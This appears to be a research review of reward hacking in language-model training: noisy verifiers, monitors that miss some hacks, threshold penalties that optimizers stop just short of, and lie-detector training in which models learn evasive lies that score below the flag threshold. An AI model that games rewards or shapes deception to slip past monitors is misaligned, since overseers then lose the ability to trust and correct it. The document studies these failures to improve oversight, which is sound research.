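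The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives a formula that shows why random errors do less damage. If r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward from a verifier with random errors is

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers it rejects. The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The second shrinks the difference between right and wrong but keeps its direction. Random errors are not harmless, though. Among the 58 studies in the survey, one found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

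Many real errors are repeatable but affect only a few prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied such errors by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of the model's accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when each worked on only one problem and 16% when a single answer worked on all of them (ranging from 2% to 56% across seeds), although the error rate was the same in both cases. Training discourages a wrong answer on every problem where the verifier rejects it, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, an answer accepted on only one becomes less likely there too.

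When a monitor consistently misses one kind of hack, penalizing the hacks it catches can make the missed kind more common. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of hack, with a monitor that caught every instance of one kind and none of the others. A penalty eliminated the kind it caught, but another kind rose from 1.6% of responses before this training to about 26%, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer hacked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which used the same environment, penalties based on the true labels kept hacking below 20% without harming legitimate performance.

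Ward and colleagues also tried letting flagged responses keep their reward but update only a separate set of added parameters, which the researchers removed after training. Hacking fell almost to zero, including the kinds the monitor never caught. The monitor didn't affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it.

### An earlier study with different results

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, reported better results for real monitors. They trained the same model on the same loophole, but for 200 steps and with three seeds per condition. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of the three runs ended in hacking.

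The difference most likely comes from the probe. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of hacking on the same kind of problem, including this loophole, whereas the standard 2026 probe was trained only on other kinds of deception. The 2026 study also found that probes trained on the same kind of hack suppress it well. The earlier runs were also shorter, which left less time for evasion, and three seeds can easily give a misleading result when each run's outcome is close to all or nothing.

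The two studies also differ on screening. In the 2025 study, screening with true labels limited hacking to 0.9%, but the researchers already saw a slow increase that did not occur with penalties. Hacking rose much further in the longer runs of the 2026 study, *Steering RL Training*, where it exceeded 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty, across all monitors. At equal monitor accuracy, however, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems, probably because false alarms removed good responses instead of punishing them. If a monitor drops more than half of the responses, the few hacks it misses can make up most of what remains.

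### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked in programming (lower thresholds, easier problems, screening for probes and a stronger judge) and tried them on two other tasks. In the first, the model answered medical questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The standard probe penalty had no effect on this flattery. The improved version reduced it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

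The second task was to write short biographies, with a reward that overweighted detail, which encouraged invented facts. The improved judge reduced responses with invented facts by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced them by only 9. Easier problems and screening made the probe slightly less effective here, so the recommendations from the programming task do not automatically apply to other tasks. The probe caught 68% of hallucinations in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

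All three tasks used the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers knew each loophole and could label hacks reliably. They expect larger models to be capable of more sophisticated behavior, and hacks outside the laboratory to be more varied and harder to define. A developer who doesn't know the loophole also can't calculate the monitor's true positive rate, which is needed to determine how large the penalty must be.

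## Thresholds and behavior that stops just short of them

In the programming experiments, penalties failed mainly because the monitor made mistakes or because hacking still increased the net reward. A threshold can cause trouble even when the score is accurate and the penalty is heavy. The penalty jumps at the threshold and is constant on either side, so an optimizer that finds the threshold does best by stopping just short of it.

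### The best response to a step or a slope

Suppose a model can misbehave to any degree x between 0 and 1, and earns a reward of x for doing so. For example, a sales assistant might make more sales the more it exaggerates. The monitor measures x exactly, and the developer considers three penalties.

| Penalty | Reward after the penalty | Best x for the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 if x reaches 0.6, otherwise nothing | x below 0.6, x − 2 from there on | Just under 0.6 |
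| 1.5x | −0.5x | 0 |
| 0.8x | 0.2x | 1 |

Any threshold penalty above 0.4 gives the same result, because 0.4 is the most the model can gain by crossing the threshold. The proportional penalty eliminates the misbehavior if its rate is above 1 but leaves it at the maximum if the rate is below 1. A developer who doesn't know how much the misbehavior earns therefore takes less risk with a threshold, but has to accept any misbehavior below it.

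The proportional penalty has an all-or-nothing effect only if each bit of misbehavior earns the same amount. If misbehavior earns √x instead, most of the gain comes early, and the best x under a penalty of kx is 1/(4k²), which is 0.11 for a penalty of 1.5x and 0.39 for 0.8x. Even the weaker proportional penalty now limits misbehavior more than the threshold, which still leaves x just under 0.6.

With a step, partial improvement also doesn't reduce the penalty. In the original model, moving from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.2 and leaves the penalty at 2. An optimizer that starts at 0.9 and makes only small changes will therefore go up to 1 rather than down to 0.6, even though its reward after the penalty would be much higher below the threshold.

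### How noise creates a safety margin

Now suppose the monitor's score equals x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, drawn afresh for each response. The expected reward becomes

x − 2Φ((x − 0.6)/0.1),

where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as in the earlier formula for a smoothed flag. A model that stays at 0.6 now gets flagged half the time and earns −0.4 on average. Its best choice is the point where a little more misbehavior adds as much to the expected penalty as it earns, which means

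20φ((x − 0.6)/0.1) = 1.

The solution is x ≈ 0.40. At that level the monitor flags about 2% of responses, and the model earns about 0.35 on average.

With a penalty of P and noise of size σ, the distance between the best x and the threshold is

σ√(2 ln(P/(σ√(2π)))).

The table applies this to a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 0.6.

| Noise σ | Best x | Responses flagged at the best x | Honest responses flagged (x = 0) |
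|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.9% | Practically none |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.1% | About one in a billion |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.48 | 0.12 | 16% | 11% |

Uncertainty makes the model stay further from the threshold, but the monitor then also flags honest responses more often. With this threshold and penalty, adding noise lowers the best x only to about 0.12. Even more noise raises it again, because the flags then depend too little on what the model does.

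To eliminate the misbehavior at a noise level of 0.1, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.20. The monitor would then flag 2.1% of fully honest responses.

The safety margin also depends on the noise being drawn anew each time, because an optimizer can learn to exploit errors that stay fixed. Under the proportional penalties, the noise averages out, so the best x is still 0 or 1.

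### Severe penalties that almost never apply

Economists have developed a theory of thresholded and smooth incentives by studying how to pay workers whose effort an employer can't observe. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a surprising result by James Mirrlees. A worker's output equals effort plus normally distributed luck. The employer pays a fixed wage unless output falls below a cutoff, in which case she punishes the worker. By continuing to lower the cutoff and increase the punishment, she can get as close as she likes to the outcome she would achieve if she could observe effort directly.

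A simpler case shows why this might work. If luck can only add between 0 and 1 to a worker's effort, then any output below the required effort proves that the worker slacked. The employer can punish such output as harshly as she likes without ever punishing a diligent worker. Normally distributed luck has no such limit, but extremely low output is far more likely if the worker slacked than if he didn't, so it almost proves that he slacked.

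The same thing happens in the model of misbehavior with noise of 0.1. The table shows the highest threshold at which full honesty is the best choice.

| Penalty | Threshold | Honest responses flagged | Average penalty for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.1% | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.15% | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 0.013% | 0.026 |

A hundredfold increase in the penalty cuts false alarms by a factor of about 160. But honest responses' average loss falls slowly, and it approaches zero only because Gaussian noise rarely produces extreme scores. With logistic noise of the same standard deviation, honest responses would lose at least 0.055 on average, however severe the penalty.

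GRPO would also blunt a severe penalty, because it rescales the rewards within each group. If one response in a group of 16 loses 200 points and the rewards are otherwise equal, its advantage is the same as if it had lost 2. Making the penalty larger mainly shrinks the effect of other reward differences in the group. For example, a response that earned 3 points for solving the task would have an advantage only about 0.06 higher than one that earned nothing.

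*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) makes a more practical case for pass/fail pay. It considers an employer who has many signals about a single choice by the worker, such as repeated quality scans of one product. As the number of signals grows, two-level pay approaches the ideal outcome exponentially fast, and no contract can approach it faster. Pay that rises linearly with measured performance approaches it much more slowly. The cutoff has to be lenient, because with plenty of data the main waste comes from giving a fail to workers who did what the employer wanted.

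### When the agent can see the edge coming

Pass/fail pay works less well if people can adjust their behavior along the way. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, someone who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, may push sales into the next month to get a head start. With a fixed commission per sale, every sale earns the same amount, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying one.

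Holmström and Milgrom (1987) formalized this argument in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In their model, the worker sees all past results before choosing how hard to work in each period, and the worker's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth. The best contract then pays a linear function of total sales. They attribute this partly to the worker's many possible strategies, which allow the worker to "undermine and exploit" more complicated contracts.

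An AI agent on a long task could be in the salesperson's position if a monitor adds up suspicion over the whole task and raises one flag at the end. An agent that has done nothing suspicious so far can misbehave a little without being flagged, and one that has certainly passed the threshold will be flagged whatever it does next. Frick and colleagues' theory better fits a single short response.

Linear pay protects against manipulation of timing, but not of the measure itself. Suppose an employer values real work e₁ but can only measure e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is effort spent on making the figures look good. If each kind of effort costs the worker half its square, a worker who earns α per measured unit chooses e₁ = e₂ = α. The value of the work minus the cost of all effort is then α − α², which is highest at α = 1/2, whereas the best rate would be 1 if manipulation were impossible. A penalty proportional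 to a monitor's score likewise doesn't protect against manipulation of the score.

### Taxpayers just below the line

Tax records provide unusually clear evidence of how people respond to a threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied all personal income tax returns filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. Each tax bracket's rate applied to a person's entire income, so the tax bill jumped at the cutoff between brackets, which economists call a notch. When a self-employed person's income passed 300,000 rupees, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, which added 7,500 rupees to the bill. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees kept less after tax than someone who earned 300,000.

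Self-employed taxpayers bunched below every notch. At the notches Kleven and Waseem analyzed in detail, the excess number of taxpayers was 16 to 44 times the number they would have expected in a single narrow income band. When a 2008 reform removed the notches for wage earners, the bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared. The reform also introduced kinks, where a higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff, but these produced little or no bunching.

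The cliff edge had this effect on people who otherwise responded little to tax rates. Kleven and Waseem estimate that self-employed people would raise their earnings by only about 1% to 3% if they could keep 10% more of each additional rupee.

Even so, between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people in income ranges where a lower income would have left them with more money stayed there. Many seem to have misunderstood the tax schedule or not known about it. Kleven and Waseem estimate that bunching would be two to five times larger without such obstacles. These obstacles matter less for a training algorithm, which can respond to a penalty without understanding it.

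Bunching also doesn't show whether people earned less or only reported less. For wage earners, whose employers report their pay separately, Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. Outputs that gather below a monitor's threshold are similarly ambiguous.

### Training with a thresholded lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what a language model learns when a lie detector's flags influence its training. They built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts. In one example, the facts state that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive response denies any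 incidents.

The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, used 90% to train the model and kept 5% for testing. They could vary the detector's true positive rate by moving its threshold. The true positive rate was about 68% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% at a false positive rate of 1%.

They then simulated cheap reviewers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive reviewers, who recognize lies but see only flagged responses. An unflagged lie therefore earned 2 points, a truthful response 1 point and a flagged lie −1. A truthful response kept its point even if the detector flagged it, because the expensive reviewer would confirm it was true.

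Cundy and Gleave turned these points into preferences with the standard formula for reward models. The simulated reviewers preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (The paper prints 5% for flagged lies, but its formula gives 12%, as does the follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.)

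They used two training methods on the same preference pairs. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the pairs, then had it score new responses that the language model wrote during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The model doesn't write any responses during DPO, so it has little opportunity to discover new ways of lying.

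GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive and agreed with human judgments 91% of the time. The detector processed these responses using a frozen copy of the original model.

### How deception rose as the detector weakened

With GRPO, the share of deceptive responses jumped to more than 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. When that rate was above 90%, the models mostly told the truth. With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got weaker, but stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. The original model had lied in about 22% of its responses, so DPO did more to keep deception from rising than to reduce it.

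GRPO produced a high rate of deception, even though indiscriminate lying would have scored worse than telling the truth. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3t points on average. At a true positive rate of 70%, that is −0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the truth. GRPO must therefore have reinforced the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was weak, with a true positive rate of about 68%. A larger penalty made the models more honest, and when its weight β was below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. The earlier formula for the optimum under this penalty implies that a one-point advantage makes a response only about 7 times more likely at β = 0.5, far less than at β = 0.1, the standard setting in this study. This estimate is rough because GRPO also rescales the rewards.

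At β = 0.001, every response followed a template that began with a promise of caution and then cited vague "initial reports". A developer would notice this immediately. The responses at β = 0.1 were more worrying because they were varied and fluent. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, changing β made much less difference, and models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 10% of responses at any β.

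Each result comes from at least two random seeds, one dataset and simulated reviewers who follow a fixed rule, so the exact true positive rate at which deception replaces honesty would probably differ in other setups.

### Lies between the threshold and the truth

Cundy and Gleave examined a model they had trained with GRPO and a detector that caught only 57% of lies. On 100 test prompts, 93% of its responses were lies, and nearly all of them scored below the threshold used in training. But many scored much higher than truthful responses to the same prompts. The model had learned to write lies that scored below the threshold, and the labels gave it no extra reward for bringing their scores down to the level of truthful responses. A developer could therefore still catch many of these lies with a lower threshold, but would get more false alarms.

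Scores for one prompt from a similar model show how far below the threshold a lie can fall. The question was whether anyone had independently verified the claims in a museum exhibit, which were invented. The last column gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which make very small probabilities easier to compare.

| Response | Detector's probability of a lie | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Lie from the dataset | 0.99999 | 11.7 |
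| Threshold in training | Above 0.999 | Above 6.9 |
| Trained model, direct lie | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| Trained model, evasive lie | 0.00064 | −7.4 |
| Trained model, partly true | 0.0000022 | −13.0 |
| Truthful response from the dataset | 0.000000018 | −17.8 |

Even the direct lie scored well below the threshold, so these responses do not cluster just under it as Pakistani incomes did. A cutoff of 0.0001 would catch the direct lie and the evasive response without flagging the truthful one, but we can't tell from one prompt how many honest responses such a low cutoff would flag on others.

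How well a lower threshold would work also depends on the training method. A DPO model, trained with a detector that caught 82% of lies, told the truth 85% of the time, but its responses also had raised scores, so lowering the threshold for that model would mostly add false alarms.

If a developer lowers the threshold and then trains on the new flags, the model can learn to stay just below the new threshold instead. The lower threshold does help find lies the model has already learned, as long as the model hasn't adapted to it.

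### Reward models that turn flags back into slopes

The gap between the lies and the threshold may come from the reward model. The language model never received the detector's flags, only the reward model's output, which could take any value.

Suppose the reward model gives a lie a probability q of being one that the detector misses. The lie's expected reward is then

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

A new wording that raises q from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.3 points, even if the detector would flag both versions. With the flags alone, the model would have learned nothing from a group made up entirely of flagged lies. The reward model restores the slope that the threshold had removed. It also blurs the position of the threshold, much as noise does in the simple model, so the model being trained can do better by staying some distance away.

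The slope is only as good as what the reward model has learned about the detector, which depends on how many missed lies were in its training data. A lie earns more than the truth when q exceeds 2/3. Without the text, the reward model's estimate of q should be the detector's miss rate, 1 − t. By Bayes' rule, q exceeds 2/3 only if the lie's features are more than 2t/(1 − t) times as common among missed lies as among caught ones. The table gives this ratio and the number of missed lies in the 58,500 training examples.

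| True positive rate | Missed lies in the training data | Average reward for a lie | Ratio needed for a lie to beat the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 25,155 | 0.29 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 17,550 | −0.10 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 11,700 | −0.40 | 8 |
| 90% | 5,850 | −0.70 | 18 |
| 95% | 2,925 | −0.85 | 38 |
| 99% | 585 | −0.97 | 198 |

A better detector therefore makes the reward model's task harder in two ways, by leaving it fewer examples of successful lies and by requiring stronger evidence from each new one. This fits a finding by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their reward models always separated caught lies from honest responses easily, but how well they separated missed lies from honest responses varied a good deal with the detector's true positive rate.

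Cundy and Gleave tested the effect of giving the reward model more information. Their standard version learned only from which response won each comparison, and the winner was partly random. A categorical version learned from the number of points each response received, which indicated whether the detector had caught each lie. Its output was the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities, as in the formula above.

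Models trained with the categorical version exploited the labels more readily. They became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the standard version. Elsewhere in the paper, Cundy and Gleave put the switch to honesty for the standard version at 70% to 75%, so the difference may be smaller.

When the detector caught 88% of lies, the categorical reward model recognized about 35% of the lies the detector missed, and the language model lied roughly 25% of the time. When the detector caught 70%, those figures rose to about 55% and 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest improvement in recognition can alone explain the large increase in lying. One possible explanation is that lying becomes the best policy as soon as the most promising lies earn more reward than the truth. The proportional penalty in the simple model produces the same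 kind of jump, since a small change in its rate around 1 moves the best x from 0 to 1.

DPO partly avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model to score new responses. In GRPO, the detector labeled a fixed set of examples, but the reward model trained on those labels then scored the language model's new responses, including any new lies, throughout training. The optimizer can therefore query the reward model just as often when the detector's output for each example is limited.

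### Honest responses near the threshold

In the main experiments, false alarms cost the developer money but didn't reduce the reward for honesty. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper arrangement, SOLiD-Defer, which drops the expensive reviewers and gives every flagged response a reward of −1, even if it is truthful. With 60,000 pairs, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expensive reviews.

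But honest responses now also face the sharp change in reward at the threshold, and false alarms give the reward model more information about what the detector flags. If the detector caught every lie and flagged many truths, the best policy would be to tell the truth in a way that avoids flags. In preliminary tests, the method that uses fewer resources worked about as well as the original at true positive rates of 80% to 90%. Deception rose again at higher true positive rates, where false alarms became common, although this result came largely from a single training run.

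Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the two arrangements gave very similar results when the detector had few false alarms. They also found that undetected lies fell from 34% of responses at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion, with a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data and KL divergence held at about the same level for all sizes. Probes detect lies more easily in larger models, although larger reward models might have been expected to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples.

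Low thresholds caused many more false alarms when the detector's training data didn't match the responses it had to judge. With thresholds that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on other models' text flagged more than half of the model's own truthful responses, again with a threshold low enough to catch most lies. A developer who wants to lower the threshold to catch a model's new lies therefore needs to measure false alarms on that model's own honest responses.

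## The case for coarse scores from learned judges

In the lie-detector experiments, a reward model's graded output restored part of the slope that the threshold had removed. Some researchers now argue that fine grading is a weakness of reward models. A reward model usually gives two equally good answers different scores, and training then favors the higher-scoring answer even though it is no better.

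### How optimizing against a reward model goes wrong

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 90,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

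As optimization continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem.

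Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for high noise, but the gold score still rises. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises by 80% of any gain in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data, but a proxy that has learned to favor length will also give high scores to answers that are far too long.

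*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that a curve of the same form fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. When data is the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 22%, ignoring constants.

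*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem mainly to excessive variation in the size of a reward model's internal activation vectors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) blames noisy labels and systematic biases such as length and style. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes training reward models to filter out information irrelevant to people's preferences. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), linear probes can reduce simple biases such as length, but flattery and a preference for particular models' styles are harder to remove.

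Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, instead leave the reward model as it is and make its output coarser.

### Equal answers with unequal scores

Many questions have several equally good answers. One of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019." The tournament had singles and doubles champions, so six of their eight candidate answers were right. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and the doubles champion Robert Farah −19.3. A language model trained on these scores would learn to name Djokovic. That preference is harmless, but the same process could teach a model to write longer or more flattering answers.

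Two measures separate this fault from ordinary errors. Both use a tolerance ε, and score differences up to ε count as ties.

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores more than ε higher.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. Its complement is oversensitivity.

With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon question was 83.3%, but its specificity was only 25%. Most benchmarks would not reveal this weakness because they rest on the assumption that one response is always better than the others. The best reward models match the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench, one such benchmark.

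### Why the raw score cannot exceed 5/6

Viswanathan and colleagues write the score of a response y as

r(y) = s · u(y) + c + η(y).

Here u is the response's true quality (a whole number), s is the score difference between adjacent levels of quality, and c is a constant. The last term, η, is bias, the part of the score that is unrelated to quality. A given response always has the same bias, so a model can learn which kinds of response have high bias.

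They assume that η always lies between −s/2 and s/2. Scores from different levels then never overlap, so the reward model ranks every better response above every worse one. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score.

Now suppose that η is equally likely to take any value in its range, and measure ε in units of s. If one response is a level better than another, their scores differ by 1 plus the difference between their biases. That difference has a triangular distribution between −1 and 1, and the areas of its tails give

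D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2 and Spec(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)².

The average of the two measures is 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4. Its slope, 1 − 3ε/2, is zero at ε = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6. If quality has only two levels, a threshold halfway between them gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, so both measures are perfect.

| Output | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
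| Raw score, ε = 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, ε = 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| Raw score, ε = 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Threshold at the midpoint | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GRPO applies no tolerance, so the first row describes ordinary training. But the average is a poor measure of a score's usefulness for training. A reward model that gave every response the same score would also average 50%, with no discriminative ability and perfect specificity. It would give GRPO no training signal, whereas a perfect ranking at least rewards better answers.

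Viswanathan and colleagues also prove that the threshold has the higher average when the bias is Gaussian, and therefore unbounded. The table applies their formulas to three sizes of bias. The second column shows how often the raw score ranks a good response above a bad one, however small the difference.

| Gap between levels, in standard deviations of bias | Good above bad, raw score | Good above bad, threshold | Average, raw score at its best tolerance | Average, threshold |
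|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
| 2 | 92% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 96% | 89% | 96% |

With a gap of 2 standard deviations, the threshold ranks far fewer pairs correctly than the raw score does, but most of the rest are ties, which give training no signal. The threshold ranks the bad response higher in 2.5% of pairs, compared with 8% for the raw score.

### Grouping responses by uncertainty

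In practice, nobody knows where the levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout. They run the reward model four times on each response, each time switching off a random 2% of its internal units. The more the score varies between runs, the less certain it is.

Let m be the difference between two responses' scores and v the standard deviation of that difference, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). The probability that the true difference is smaller than a chosen margin Δ is then

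Φ((Δ − m)/v) − Φ((−Δ − m)/v).

Responses can share a group only if this probability exceeds a minimum for every pair in the group. Every response in a group gets the same whole-number reward, and groups with higher average scores get higher rewards.

For Skywork V1, two answers can share a group only if their scores have at least an 80% probability of being within 10 points of each other. Suppose dropout gives each Wimbledon answer's score a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability is 86% for Djokovic and the doubles champion Hsieh Su-wei, who scored −8.2, so they can share a group. Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's doubles partner, scored −15.4, so his probability with Djokovic is only 7%. They can't share a group, and the method would still reward one right answer more than another.

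Dropout also measures uncertainty rather than bias. If a reward model consistently favors long answers, every run may give them a high score, and the method will treat the difference as real unless it falls within the margin.

Grouping needs no retraining of the reward model, and it made GRPO training about 15% slower.

### Tests on questions with several right answers

The "Ties" part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark contains questions like the Wimbledon one. Viswanathan and colleagues rescaled the scores for each question and used a tolerance of 0.10, which gave the raw scores their best results in most cases. The table shows each measure before and after grouping.

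| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% |

The average improved for all four models, but only GRM's specificity rose above 56%. The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain because, in a separate test of how many dropout runs are needed, the standard four gave it an average of 70.9%, almost the same as the raw score.

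Grouping looks much worse on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one. GRM's accuracy fell from 83% to 35%, because a single tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as a failure.

### Training with grouped rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether grouping prevents a model from learning a bias they had planted. They trained reward models on pairs of responses. In most pairs, only one response followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

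With 20% of these pairs, training on the raw score at first made the language model better at following instructions, then made it worse as it hedged more and more. Asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it eventually put "possibly" into sentence after sentence. With grouped rewards, it hedged less and settled on a sensible answer. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% of the biased pairs but failed badly with 20%. This test favors grouping, because the planted bias only distinguished equally correct responses, as the theory assumes.

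The broader test used the four reward models that had no planted bias. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a mixture of instructions, mathematics and ordinary user requests, using two KL penalties and three seeds per setting. They measured instruction following with IFEval and mathematics with GSM8K and the harder MATH. By their count, grouped rewards did better in 10 of the 24 comparisons, tied in 14 and did worse in none.

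The MATH results show what lies behind this count. The model solved 47.2% of these problems before training.

| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Grouped, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Grouped, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Grouping helped most with ArmoRM, whose raw scores had badly damaged the model. Even with grouping, the model solved fewer problems than before training. With Skywork V2 and the larger KL penalty, grouping lowered the average by 18 points. Viswanathan and colleagues treat this as no difference because the standard deviation across seeds was 28 points. One of the three runs had failed, with the model answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The results suggest that grouping can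 limit the damage from a poor reward model, but they do not rule out harm when the reward model is good.

### Empathetic conversation

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, found some independent support for coarse rewards while training a companion chatbot. Their scalar reward model, based on the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM, chose the more empathetic of two replies 98% of the time on its test data. But when they trained the chatbot with it, the chatbot soon learned to write replies of the maximum length. The preferred replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer, and the model had learned to overvalue length.

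The researchers then had WorldPM estimate the probability that each new reply was better than a fixed reference reply. This delayed the start of reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Replacing the probability with a yes or no delayed it further. Neither change removed the bias toward length, so the chatbot still exploited it, but later in training.

Another part of the same project shows that a yes/no reward can still fail badly. Zhang and colleagues rewarded replies that a judge classified as written by a human. When leading language models were the judges, the reward kept rising while the chatbot produced strange text that fooled the judges. A judge trained for the task was right 91% of the time, but it read each reply without the preceding conversation, and the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. Rounding a judge's output doesn't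 help when the judge confidently misclassifies a reply.

### If quality has more than two levels

The argument for a single threshold assumes that true quality has two levels. That assumption is reasonable for an answer naming a Wimbledon champion or solving an arithmetic problem, but less so for an essay or a conversation with someone in distress.

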